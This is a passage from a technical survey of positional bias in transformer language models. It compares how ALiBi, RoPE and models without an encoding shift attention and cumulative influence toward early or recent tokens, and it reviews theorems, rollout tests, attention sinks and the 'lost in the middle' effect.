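where $\Theta$ means that the true value lies between two constant multiples of the expression. The binomial coefficient counts the routes, which are the ways of dividing $d$ backward steps among $t+1$ layers. The penalties along a route add up to $md$ however the steps are divided, so every route carries the same factor $e^{-md}$. More distant tokens therefore have more routes, but each of them carries less.

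Going from distance $d$ to $d+1$ multiplies the expression by $e^{-m}(t+d+1)/(d+1)$. This factor is greater than 1 as long as $d+1$ is less than $t/(e^m-1)$, so the peak lies at a distance of about

$$d^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}.$$

For 32 layers, $d^*$ is 48 tokens with a slope of 1/2 and about 7,900 tokens with a slope of 1/256. So a preference for recent tokens in every layer does not necessarily produce one overall. In the two-layer example, $d^*$ is 1 and the formula gives equal values for distances 0 and 1, which roughly matches the 0.327 and 0.354 found above.

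When content scores are equal and the position is far enough from the start of the text, the formula is exact apart from a common factor. Each layer with slope $m$ then moves influence back by a random number of positions, on average $1/(e^m-1)$. If a layer averages eight heads with the standard slopes, the mean step is 63 tokens, and the head with the smallest slope contributes half of that. The heads with the smallest slopes therefore largely determine how far back a deep ALiBi model reaches.

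With real content, the bounds are too loose to locate the peak. They depend on the spread of the content scores, and the gap between them multiplies with each layer. For a spread of 5.69 and a slope of 1/2, the constants in the proof make the upper bound more than 100,000 times the lower one in a single layer. A real profile could lie anywhere between the bounds and peak at a different position than they do.

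Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for RoPE (Theorem 4.7), under the same assumptions of small content angles and slow rotation as their single-layer result. The factor $e^{-md}$ becomes $e^{-c\,d^2\theta^2}$, and the peak again moves back as layers are added. With $\theta$ = 1/10,000, $c = 1$ and 32 layers, the peak would be about 39,000 tokens back. The theorem's conditions limit the text to about 31,000 tokens, so the expression is largest at the first token in any text they allow. As in the single-layer result, the exponential factor stays within fixed limits, so the theorem barely distinguishes a slow RoPE head from one without an encoding.

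### Recency in scores and primacy in influence

Kim and colleagues found that normalization makes attention scores rise toward recent tokens even without positional encoding, while Wu and colleagues prove that the mask favours the earliest tokens. Both results can hold in the same network because the first concerns scores within one layer and the second concerns cumulative influence across layers. Suppose each token in layer 1 of a three-token model attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it, and the last token in layer 2 gives the three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Although the layer 2 weights favour recent tokens, the cumulative influences of the three input tokens on the last token's output are 0.517, 0.317 and 0.167, so the first token has the most influence.

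Kim and colleagues' effect needs layer normalization, which the theorem leaves out. Herasimchyk and colleagues also distinguish the two analyses, saying that Kim and colleagues' analysis concerns the ordering of local attention scores.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how strongly each position drives next-word predictions in each layer. Recency bias grew steadily with depth, while primacy bias was slight and faded. Scrambling the words barely changed these profiles. This measure, too, differs from cumulative influence, because it covers only the positions that matter within a given layer. By the upper layers, much of the information from early tokens has already moved to later positions, and after the last layer only the final position's vector feeds the prediction. Recency bias should therefore grow with depth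 even if the final vector draws mostly on the first token.

### Residual connections keep influence near the end

Herasimchyk and colleagues account for residual connections by replacing each attention matrix with

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the output that comes from attention in layer $t$. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout sets it to 1/2 everywhere, and Wu and colleagues in effect set it to 1. Repeating the two-layer example with half residual gives:

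| Last token's influences | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, no residual | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| ALiBi, no residual | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.327 |
| NoPE, half residual | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |
| ALiBi, half residual | 0.151 | 0.231 | 0.617 |

The residual connection moves influence toward the last token with or without ALiBi's penalty. The NoPE profile becomes U-shaped, since the first and last tokens have more influence than the middle one. With ALiBi, the profile rises steadily toward the end.

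Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that both effects hold generally if each attention matrix is stochastically monotone, which means that for every cut-off $k$, a later query puts no more weight on the first $k$ tokens than an earlier query does. Under this condition, adding a layer on top never reduces the influence of the first $k$ tokens on the last token, because the new layer averages over positions whose vectors draw on those tokens at least as much as the last position's does. Lowering $\lambda_t$ in any layer, with the attention matrices fixed, never increases that influence.

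### The multi-layer theorem for encodings

Proposition 4.4 in Herasimchyk and colleagues is the closest thing to a general proof that encodings cause recency in deep models. It compares two stacks of layers, one with the positional term and one without, on five premises:

- Both stacks have a causal mask.
- In every layer, both have the same content scores.
- The positional term never decreases from an earlier key to a later one.
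- Each layer has the same mixing share $\lambda_t$ in both stacks.
- The attention matrices without the positional term are stochastically monotone.

Then, for the last token $n$ and every cut-off $k < n$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} P^{\text{PE}}_{nj} \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} P^{\text{NoPE}}_{nj}.$$

In other words, the encoding shifts cumulative influence toward later tokens, or leaves it unchanged.

The proof starts at the last token and works down through the layers. In the top layer, by the single-row result, the encoding shifts weight toward later positions. In the next layer down, every row has also shifted toward later tokens, which can only add to the recency bias. The stack with the encoding also starts this layer from later positions, which adds to the bias because monotonicity guarantees that later positions draw on later tokens.

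As in the single-row case, ALiBi satisfies the theorem's premise about the positional term, but the theorem doesn't cover RoPE. The conclusion is again only about a relative shift in influence. In the two-layer example without a residual connection, ALiBi shifts influence toward later tokens, but the last token still doesn't have the most.

#### Content scores that stay fixed

Removing ALiBi from layer 1 of a real network changes the vectors that enter layer 2 and therefore its content scores, which can reverse the result. A simple example has three tokens and two layers, with no residual connections and equal content scores in layer 1. The head in layer 2 matches a feature that only token 3 originally has with one that only token 1 originally has. Its score is 9 times the share of token 3's content in the query's vector times the share of token 1's content in the key's vector.

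| Calculation | Token 1's influence on token 3 |
|---|---|
| No encoding | 0.85 |
| ALiBi (slope $\ln 2$), content scores kept from the first calculation | 0.62 |
| ALiBi (slope $\ln 2$), content scores recomputed in layer 2 | 0.92 |

The second line is the theorem's comparison, and early influence falls as the theorem predicts. With two layers, only the layer 1 matrix needs to be monotone, and it is here. The third line shows what the network would compute. The penalty in layer 1 makes token 3 keep 4/7 of its own content instead of 1/3. This raises its match with token 1 from 3 to 5.14, a gain of 2.14, which exceeds the penalty of 1.39.

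An experiment by Herasimchyk and colleagues gives some idea of how strong this feedback is in trained models, although it changes the mixing of attention and residual rather than the encoding. They multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in three ALiBi and three RoPE models and predicted the resulting shift with the attention matrices held fixed. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a factor of 0.8 lowered the share of the first 26 tokens by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21. The measured shifts were generally smaller than the predicted ones, and the researchers suggest that changes in later layers dampen them. They avoided larger factors, whose effects compound over the layers, and removing an encoding altogether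 is a much larger change, so the experiment is only mild support for ignoring the feedback.

#### The same mixing share

Holding $\lambda_t$ fixed also ignores differences in the length of the heads' outputs. An average over many unrelated vectors is short, so a head that concentrates on a few recent tokens produces a longer output than one that spreads its attention over the whole text. Suppose the value vectors are unrelated and as long as the vector to which the layer adds its output. At position 1,000, a NoPE head that attends evenly then produces an output about 3% as long as that vector, and an ALiBi head with slope 1/2 produces one about half as long.

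Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate the mixing share from such lengths with the formula

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\text{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|},$$

where $X^{(t-1)}$ and $X^{(t)}$ are the vectors before and after the attention update. If the update is at right angles to the incoming vector, the share is 0.016 for the NoPE head and 0.27 for the ALiBi head. Over 32 layers, the last token keeps 60% of the influence on itself without the encoding and only 0.3% with it.

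Under these assumptions, ALiBi moves influence from the last token to the tokens shortly before it, on average about 13 places back. The NoPE model spreads the remaining 40% over the whole text. The average position still moves later with ALiBi, but the inequality fails at the last cut-off because the first 999 tokens together gain influence. Trained models can compensate by making their value vectors longer or shorter, so the size of this effect in practice is an open question.

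#### Monotone attention matrices

The monotonicity premise fails when a later token copies information from an early one, as a pronoun might from a name at the start of a text. Suppose that in layer 1, token 3 gives token 1 a hundred times the weight it gives each of the other tokens, and token 2 attends almost only to itself. In layer 2, token 3 gives equal weight to positions 2 and 3 and almost none to position 1. Adding ALiBi with slope $\ln 2$ to both layers changes the last token's influences as follows.

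| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoding | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.005 |
| ALiBi | 0.631 | 0.344 | 0.025 |

In layer 2, the penalty moves weight from position 2 to position 3, as the single-row result requires. But position 3 holds mostly a copy of token 1, so the shift raises the influence of the earliest token. The effect is smaller with half residual, where token 1's influence rises from 0.371 to 0.394.

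Herasimchyk and colleagues checked how often their matrices violate the condition by comparing pairs of queries at every cut-off. For ALiBi models, at most one comparison in a million failed. For RoPE models, 0.42% failed, by less than 0.0001 in attention weight on average.

These matrices all come from models with encodings, while the premise concerns the matrices without them. This matters less for an additive term, because the proof also works if the matrices with the encoding are monotone. However, the ALiBi matrices in the paper's rollouts contain no content scores. A row of pure ALiBi weights always shifts later as the query moves later, so these matrices are monotone by construction, regardless of how real content scores behave. The RoPE matrices do include content, but RoPE adds no positional term to the scores, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

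They are also averages over many texts, which can be monotone even when individual texts aren't. A head that copies from the start in one text and from the middle in another may look smooth on average. The row-by-row shift remains after averaging because it holds in each text separately. The multi-layer result for a single text still depends on monotonicity in that text, or on some other reason why copying does not reverse the shift.

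### Infinitely many layers

Wu and colleagues left open why real models do not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this to residual connections, which the earlier analysis left out. Under similar conditions on the matrices, they prove that the first token's influence tends to 1 if the sum of all the mixing shares, $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots$, is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some influence on itself, however many layers follow.

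A constant share, however small, always leads to collapse because its sum over the layers grows without limit. If the share starts at 1/2 and halves with each layer, the sum is 1 and every token keeps at least 29% of its influence on itself.

An additive encoding doesn't change which of the two happens, as long as its term stays within a fixed range, as ALiBi's does for any fixed text length. Such an encoding can slow the collapse, perhaps enormously, but can't prevent it in this limit. Models have a few dozen layers, though, and the theorem doesn't determine how close any of them is to the limit.

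### The rollout test on ten pretrained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared predicted influence profiles with measured ones in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five use ALiBi (Falcon-RW and two sizes each of BLOOM and MPT). The other five use RoPE (Qwen3, SmolLM3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5), though SmolLM3 leaves it out of some layers.

The study measured influence by the size of the gradient, which is how much the probability of the predicted next token changes when one input embedding changes slightly. It averaged this over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens from each of three collections. It predicted influence from each model's depth and mask, and from mixing shares measured in the model. For ALiBi, it set all content scores to zero, so only the penalties remained. This is impossible for RoPE because the rotation acts on the content itself, so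 the study averaged the contributions that tokens make to each other's vectors in the running model.

Each prediction's score is its Wasserstein distance from the measured profile. This is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text length. The table gives the means over the 30 combinations of model and text collection.

| Attention share in the prediction | Mean distance from measured influence |
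|---|---|
| 1 in every layer (attention only) | 0.62 |
| 1/2 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

In a text of 256 tokens, a distance of 0.09 corresponds to moving influence by an average of 23 positions, and 0.62 to 158. The attention-only profiles put nearly all influence on the first few tokens, whereas the measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. Blanking out input tokens instead of taking gradients gave a similar result, with a mean distance of 0.10 for the measured shares. The two methods of measuring influence differed by 0.06, so little of the remaining error can clearly be attributed to the prediction. On 2,048-token texts, the measured shares still did best for every model, but for the smaller BLOOM they barely beat a fixed half (0.14 against 0.15).

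For the ALiBi models, a calculation that ignores content comes strikingly close, which suggests that the mask, the penalties and the residual connections account for most of the profile when averaged over many texts. However, this is only an indirect test of Proposition 4.4, because the comparison varies the treatment of the residual connection rather than the encoding, and none of the ten models is entirely without an encoding. It shows that rollout can describe models with encodings, but not how much their profiles would change without them.

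### An exact baseline with random weights

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that mixing shares taken from trained models can't separate the architecture's effect from what the models learned. He therefore studies transformers with random weights, where attention is nearly even and the influence of token $j$ on the last of $L$ tokens after $H$ layers has an exact formula:

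$$P_{Lj} = \binom{L-1}{j-1} \sum_{r=0}^{L-j} \frac{(-1)^r}{(j+r)^H} \binom{L-j}{r}.$$

Here $r$ is only a counting index. For three tokens this gives the NoPE columns of the ten-layer table above. For long texts it approaches a smooth density over the relative position $x = j/L$:

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, influence is spread evenly across the text. As layers are added, it concentrates at the start. The first tenth of the text holds 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 80% after four and 99.7% after eight.

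If attention has the same share $\alpha$ in every layer, the last token keeps $(1-\alpha)^H$ of the influence through the residual path alone, and the rest is a weighted mixture of the densities for 1 to $H$ layers. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 24 layers and $\alpha = 1/2$, the last token keeps less than one ten-millionth. An attention update a tenth as long as the incoming vector, and at right angles to it, gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.05. With the same 24 layers, the last token then keeps 29%, the first tenth of the text gets 19%, and a tenth in the middle gets about 5%.

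The right side of this U-shape is very narrow because nearly all the recency bias is toward the last token. The last tenth of the text has 33% of the influence, and the last token alone accounts for 29 percentage points of that. Adding ALiBi's eight standard slopes raises the last tenth's influence to almost 90% in a 2,048-token text with the same mixing share. In this calculation, the residual connection favours only the last token, and ALiBi extends that preference to the tokens before it.

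Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained version of the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B, with texts of 2,048 tokens. The measured gradient profile was U-shaped, and removing RoPE barely changed it (rank correlation 0.99). This is because rotation doesn't change the distribution of random queries and keys, as Barbero and colleagues explained. So RoPE adds no recency bias at the start of training. This doesn't hold for ALiBi, which applies its full penalty from the first step.

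Pretraining kept the U-shape and deepened it, raising the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from roughly 100 to roughly 1,000. The right side also widened, from the last token to the final 10–15% of the text. The trained model used RoPE, which could have caused this widening, but Chowdhury did not train a model without it for comparison. He attributes the widening to the model learning to use the context immediately before its prediction, which a NoPE model might also learn.

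### Influence profiles and "lost in the middle"

Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. both connect their U-shaped profiles with a failure known as "lost in the middle". *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) describes a test that places one relevant fact somewhere in a prompt, fills the rest with distracting text and asks a question that only this fact answers. Over many prompts and models, accuracy is higher when the fact is near the beginning or the end than when it is in the middle.

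The resemblance between the two curves suggests a connection, but they plot different things. An influence profile averages over ordinary texts, in which most tokens have little to do with the next word. The retrieval test measures whether the model can find one token that matters a great deal. A head that matches the question with the fact can give the fact a large weight even if tokens at that position usually have little influence. The prediction can also be sensitive to the first token, which often serves as an attention sink, even if that token contains nothing useful. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval failures for future work, and Chowdhury explicitly does not claim that the gradient measures retrieval accuracy.

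The architecture doesn't force a U-shape either. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) gives small counterexamples. If the value matrices are zero, a causal mask produces no primacy, because attention moves no information. If a network merely copies its input and its training loss counts all positions equally, residual connections produce no recency. Contributions can also cancel. If the residual contributions at the beginning, middle and end are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the attention contributions are −1, 1/2 and −1, each path alone is strongest at the ends, but their sum is 0, 1 and 0. Rollout can't capture this cancellation because it multiplies and adds only positive shares.

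Task results don't always follow a U shape either. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports on a model that answers questions about images using several retrieved passages. Its performance depended mainly on whether the right passage came first, and it made little use of evidence in later positions. As the right passage moved back, the share of errors in which the model answered from a wrong passage rose from 30.1% to 56.5%. The bias remained without the image, so it came from the order of the text. The influence profile of a model with strong recency bias would not predict this pattern, in which the passages nearest the answer help least.

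## What separately trained models show

In the theorems for single rows and stacked layers, the content scores are fixed. Training can change those scores to cancel or imitate an encoding's recency bias, but both become harder as the text gets longer.

If the content scores in an ALiBi head can differ by up to 5.69, the average spread in the smaller Gemma model, then four heads in a standard eight-head layer can cancel the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens, one can at 1,000, and none can at 10,000.

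To imitate ALiBi, a NoPE model can use the similarity that the causal mask creates between neighbouring vectors. In an ALiBi head with slope 1/2, the bias favours the token one place back over the token ten places back by 4.5 points. To match that gap, a NoPE head has to magnify the difference in similarity about 17 times at position 20 and 1,000 times at position 1,000. A NoPE model may find better signals, but a recency pattern it learns on short texts may well fail on long ones.

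Training on ordinary language also encourages every model to attend to recent words. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that limits on human memory keep many dependencies in text short. They cite a finding that masking everything beyond a fixed window reproduces ALiBi's performance on texts longer than those in training. A NoPE model trained on such text should also come to favour nearby words, so the gap between trained models may be smaller than the fixed calculation suggests.

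### Retrieval with no positional bias in the data

Wu and colleagues trained small networks on a lookup task. Each sequence has eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a query item. The network must output the label of an item from the query's class. In training, that item was equally likely to appear in any of the eight positions. The networks consist of single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier.

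For the test, Wu and colleagues placed the same vector at two of the eight positions and counted only the label at one of them as correct. They then swapped which position was correct and compared the two accuracies. Because the two copies match the query equally well, the difference shows which position the network is biased toward. They used 10,000 sequences per condition, with item classes that were absent from training, and averaged the results over five runs.

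The causal NoPE networks preferred earlier items, and more layers strengthened this preference. ALiBi-style decay weakened it and moved the networks toward later items. RoPE did the same to a smaller extent. The gap between the middle and last items was smaller than the gaps involving the first item. Wu and colleagues show these gaps in bar charts, without numbers.

This is the cleanest side-by-side support for the recency claim, but the penalty was unusually strong. Its slope was 0.8, while the steepest head in a standard eight-head layer has a slope of 1/2 and works alongside much shallower ones. In a sequence of 17 tokens, a slope of 0.8 gives the last item about 73,000 times the weight of the first when their content scores are equal, a difference few heads could learn to cancel.

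The result for RoPE is also hard to explain with the theory Wu and colleagues apply to it, which assumes that the model uses only slowly rotating pairs. Over 16 tokens, the slowest pair in their networks turns by about 0.002 radians, which lowers a perfectly aligned score by about two parts in a million. The shift toward later items must therefore come from the faster pairs, which can favour a particular distance as easily as they can produce a decay.

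### How far back attention goes in an addition task

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the attention weights of their trained 107-million-parameter addition models, which write out each step of the sum before giving the answer. Every step includes a copy of the remaining digits, so a model can read them either from the original problem, far back, or from the latest step, close by. For each output token, the researchers computed the distance to the attended tokens as a fraction of the current length, and pooled the results over all layers and heads.

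The ALiBi model attended mostly to nearby tokens. The NoPE model and the model with T5's learned table each had two attention peaks, one near the current position and one far back. RoPE and the absolute encoding spread attention more evenly over all distances. Compared with NoPE, ALiBi shifted attention weight toward later tokens in this experiment, mainly because the ALiBi model lacked the distant peak, while the NoPE model had the near peak even without an encoding.

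The RoPE results from this experiment and the lookup task conflict. RoPE shifted Wu and colleagues' networks toward later items, but in the addition models it flattened the peak at short distances that NoPE had. The average distance could still be similar in both addition models, since two peaks at opposite ends can average out to the middle. The study plots the distributions but gives no averages.

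To find out which encoding a NoPE model resembles most, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns layer by layer on SCAN, a dataset of short commands that the model translates into actions. For two models $A$ and $B$, the distance at layer $l$ is

$$D^{(l)}(A,B) = \min_{P \in A_l,\; Q \in B_l} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are attention heads, $P_t$ is the row of weights for the query at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the sequence, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero for identical distributions. NoPE came out closest to T5's relative encoding and farthest from RoPE and the absolute encoding, in every layer and at every input length.

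Kazemnejad and colleagues take this as a sign that NoPE models learn a relative encoding in practice. The minimum in the formula weakens that interpretation, because a single pair of similar heads makes two layers count as close even if all their other heads differ.

They also trained three models with about a billion parameters each on program code, using ALiBi, RoPE or no encoding (NoPE) and a context of 1,024 tokens. All three had similar perplexity at lengths seen in training. On longer inputs, RoPE's perplexity rose sharply. NoPE and ALiBi performed about equally well up to almost twice the training length, and beyond that ALiBi was more stable. These models are much closer to practical language models than the others in this section that were trained side by side, but the comparison covers only perplexity, not attention. Models with equal perplexity can have very different attention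 patterns, as long as those patterns are equally useful for predicting the next token.

### Recency patterns that NoPE models learn

Wu and colleagues and Vasylenko and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about whether a causal NoPE model can learn to prefer late positions.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on biased versions of the lookup task. In one version, the answer always belonged to the first or the last item, with equal probability. Networks with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE learned to favour both ends, but the causal NoPE network learned to favour only the first item. When the answer was always in the middle or always at the end, the NoPE network still favoured the beginning. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask does not have the same effect as a positional encoding, arguing that if it did, the network could learn a bias toward any position.

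Kazemnejad and colleagues' proof that a NoPE model can represent distance does not apply to the lookup networks. The proof relies on a feed-forward network in the first layer to record each token's position, and these networks have no feed-forward network between their attention layers.

Vasylenko and colleagues trained fuller models, with feed-forward networks, normalization and eight heads per layer. In one of their tasks, 2Back, the model must output the token from two places earlier. The tokens are random, so only position helps. With softmax, a two-layer NoPE model reached 99.9% accuracy on sequences of 64 tokens. Its second-layer attention map showed a diagonal line, so each query attended to a token a fixed short distance away.

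Attention in their Local Count task comes closer to a gradual decay. The input is runs of one repeated word, and the model must output how often the current word has occurred so far in its run. Barbero and colleagues proved that a single NoPE head can't tell copies of a word apart, so a NoPE model needs several layers to find where a run begins. In the third layer of a NoPE model, the attention weights faded with distance. That model used α-entmax, but the softmax model solved the task almost as well, at 99.1%.

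A NoPE model can therefore learn recency when recency helps with the task. The next table shows how softmax models performed on the two tasks when sequences were longer than those in training, which had up to 64 tokens for 2Back and up to 128 for Local Count. The RoPE models used a rescaled rotation meant for longer inputs.

| Sequence length | 2Back, NoPE | 2Back, RoPE | Local Count, NoPE | Local Count, RoPE |
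|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | – | – |
| 128 | 83.2% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.4% | 100% | 71.7% | 99.4% |
| 512 | 30.1% | 99.3% | 36.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,024 | 18.5% | 81.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| 4,096 | 9.7% | 41.1% | 4.6% | 17.3% |

On Local Count, ALiBi scored 100% at every length. NoPE got between 184 and 188 tokens right at every length from 256 to 4,096, so its accuracy roughly halved each time the sequence length doubled. The simplest explanation is that the model counts correctly for roughly the first 190 tokens and almost never after that. On 2Back, after subtracting lucky guesses, the number of correct answers also stayed within a narrow range, from about 105 at length 128 to about 150 at length 4,096.

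The recency bias that these NoPE models learned was tied to absolute position, as one would expect if they relied on the mask's similarity signal. ALiBi's preference for recent tokens, by contrast, carries over to any sequence length.

NoPE models did not always learn a useful positional pattern, even at the training length. When a two-layer model had to copy its input, NoPE with softmax produced a fully correct copy in 56.3% of cases, compared with 100% for ALiBi and RoPE. On sequences twice as long, ALiBi still reached 99.8%, while RoPE dropped to 2.8% and NoPE to zero. In another task, which required recalling several stored values from their keys, all three were perfect at 64 tokens. ALiBi was right 77.8% of the time at 4,096 tokens but only 6.8% at about 16,000, and Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the failure at that length to ALiBi's limited span.

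The paper also plots the average attended position for heads with each encoding. ALiBi stays close to the query, NoPE sits further back with what the paper calls a weak bias toward earlier positions, and RoPE resembles NoPE with more irregular swings. The heads are simulated with α-entmax, not taken from trained models. Each score is a random number between −5 and 5, plus some noise and a bonus for proximity, which falls from 2 at the query to about 1 at the start of the text. Because of this bonus, the NoPE average cannot lie before the middle of the text except by chance, so it is "early" only relative to the query's position. The plot illustrates what the encodings do to given scores and is not evidence of what models learn.

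In some tasks, recent tokens are no more useful than earlier ones. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small encoder-decoder models, with one block and one attention head on each side, to count the ones inside each of four bracketed regions in a 512-token sequence. NoPE models with a causal mask reached the best accuracy, but RoPE models found good solutions more often than NoPE models did. Models with ALiBi or absolute encodings did poorly.

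In the best NoPE model, each 1 attended only to the brackets before it, regardless of distance. If opening and closing brackets get equal weight, opening brackets make up all of the average in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth, but only half between regions. The average therefore identifies the region without measuring distance. An ALiBi penalty would change these proportions by giving more weight to later brackets. That may be why ALiBi failed, but absolute encodings have no such penalty and also failed.

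### Attention sinks under six encodings

If positional encodings pushed attention weight away from the earliest tokens, they might reduce attention sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this by training otherwise identical language models with six ways of handling position. The models had about 60 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary layers, and were trained on 5 billion tokens of the Pile. A head counts as having a sink if the first token's attention weight, averaged over all queries, exceeds 0.3 on texts of 64 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, that average would be 0.07.

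| Encoding | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Learned relative | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| RoPE | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Each model has 80 heads, so one head equals 1.25 percentage points. ALiBi and NoPE differ by a third of a head, and RoPE is less than two heads below NoPE. The models with absolute encodings have about ten more heads with a sink than NoPE, which fits with GPT-2 keeping its sink on a text that repeats one word. The model with the relative encoding has the most sinks, but its high loss shows that it did not train properly.

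These differences are small compared with the effect of weight decay, an ordinary training setting that penalizes large parameters. When Gu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 in the model with RoPE, the share of heads with a sink increased from 18% to 41%, while the loss rose only from 3.73 to 3.80.

The ALiBi result is consistent with the addition models, where ALiBi clearly favoured nearby tokens, because texts of 64 tokens are too short for the penalty to matter in half of the heads. With the standard slopes, the largest possible penalty on the first token is 31.5 in the steepest head, but only 2 in the head with slope 1/32 and 0.25 in the shallowest. About one head in five has a sink, so all the sinks could be in the shallow heads. Longer texts might reveal a difference between ALiBi and NoPE, but the measure is less sensitive on them because the share of heads above the threshold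 tends to fall with length in any model.

A sink count also does not measure how a head distributes its remaining weight. A head that puts 40% on the first token can spread the other 60% evenly or put nearly all of it on the last few tokens. A large weight on the first token does not imply much influence either. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so it adds little to the output of a head that attends to it.

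They argue that the sink stores weight that a head has no use for, because softmax forces every row to sum to 1. Three of their experiments support this:

- With a learned extra key whose value is fixed at zero, 73% of heads had a sink on that key and almost none on the first token.
- With a sigmoid function in place of softmax, and no requirement that the weights sum to 1, sinks nearly disappeared (0.44% of heads) and the loss was slightly lower.
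- With sigmoid scores that do have to sum to 1, 30% of heads had a sink again.

At a billion parameters, switching to sigmoid without normalization lowered the share from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. The sink thus seems to come mostly from normalizing the weights, while the encoding affects how easily the first token can act as the sink.

### Training data and input text

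Where an attention sink forms depends on the training data as well as the architecture. In Gu and colleagues' standard run, a sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, but none appeared when they cut the amount of training text far enough. They could also move the sink by changing the data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink moved to that token. The usual preference for the first token thus reflects both what training makes useful to ignore and the mask, which makes the first token visible to every query.

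The lookup networks with an encoding also learned whatever positional bias their training sequences contained. Their accuracy formed a U shape, highest at both ends, only when the answers in training came from both ends. Wu and colleagues ask whether ordinary language, which often places important information first or last, has a similar effect on large models. But their causal NoPE networks developed a sink even on data without positional bias, so some of the preference for early tokens need not come from the data.

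Gu and colleagues gave four pretrained models random tokens instead of natural text. The share of heads with an attention sink fell slightly in three of them, from 99% to 91% in Llama 3 8B, from 92% to 90% in Llama 2 7B and from 77% to 70% in GPT-2 XL. It fell more in Mistral 7B, from 97% to 75%.

In a related test, Rahimi and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer position profiles across texts. They moved a window of ten words through each text one word at a time, so every word they analysed appeared once at each of the ten places. For each layer, they estimated how much the vector at each place contributed to the prediction, by following gradients as the input changed from blank to the real text. They used eight texts, from spoken stories to scientific abstracts, and a shuffled copy of one story. In every layer, the profiles from different texts, including the shuffled one, correlated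 at more than 0.99.

The last two of the ten words accounted for about 30–40% of the importance in early layers, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. In the final layer, nearly all of the importance fell on the last word, as it must. The early layers are therefore more informative, and their recency bias is moderate. This bias appeared in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which use learned absolute encodings, and in Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, which use RoPE. Primacy in the early layers did not match the type of encoding either. The first two words accounted for more than 25% of the importance in some early layers of Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, but had consistently low importance in Phi-2.

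Shuffling rules out the meaning and grammar of the input as the source of these profiles, but not the training data, because all four models were trained on ordinary language before they were given the shuffled story. That training may lead a model to attend to recent words even in a text where they no longer help. The study also includes no NoPE model, so it doesn't show how much of the recency comes from the encodings.

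The profiles depend somewhat on the kind of word. Rahimi and colleagues separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, such as nouns and verbs. In most layers of all four models, function words mattered more when they were close to the prediction, while content words kept relatively more importance at the start of the window. People would probably expect this, since an article mostly constrains the next word and a noun can set the topic of a whole passage.

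## Models that use encodings in some layers or for part of training

Experiments on positional encodings usually compare a model that uses an encoding in every layer with one that uses none. Many recent large models instead use an encoding in some layers and omit it from others. In these models, a layer without an encoding (a NoPE layer) can still favour recent tokens, because earlier layers have already mixed each token with its neighbours.

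### Which layers go without an encoding

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, an open language model, has the simplest design, omitting RoPE from every fourth layer. It follows a proposal by Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Rope to Nope and Back Again* that RoPE-based methods perform less well on long contexts.

Other models combine global layers, in which a token can attend to all the text before it, with local layers, which mix mainly nearby tokens. Dawes and colleagues describe a shift away from positional encodings in the global layers. Gemma 2 (2024) used RoPE in these layers, Qwen3-Next (2025) rotated only some of the pairs, and Kimi K3 (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses no encoding in them.

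| Model | Layers without an encoding | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Every fourth layer | RoPE |
| SWAN-GPT | Global layers | Sliding-window attention |
| Tiny Aya | Global layers | Sliding-window attention with RoPE |
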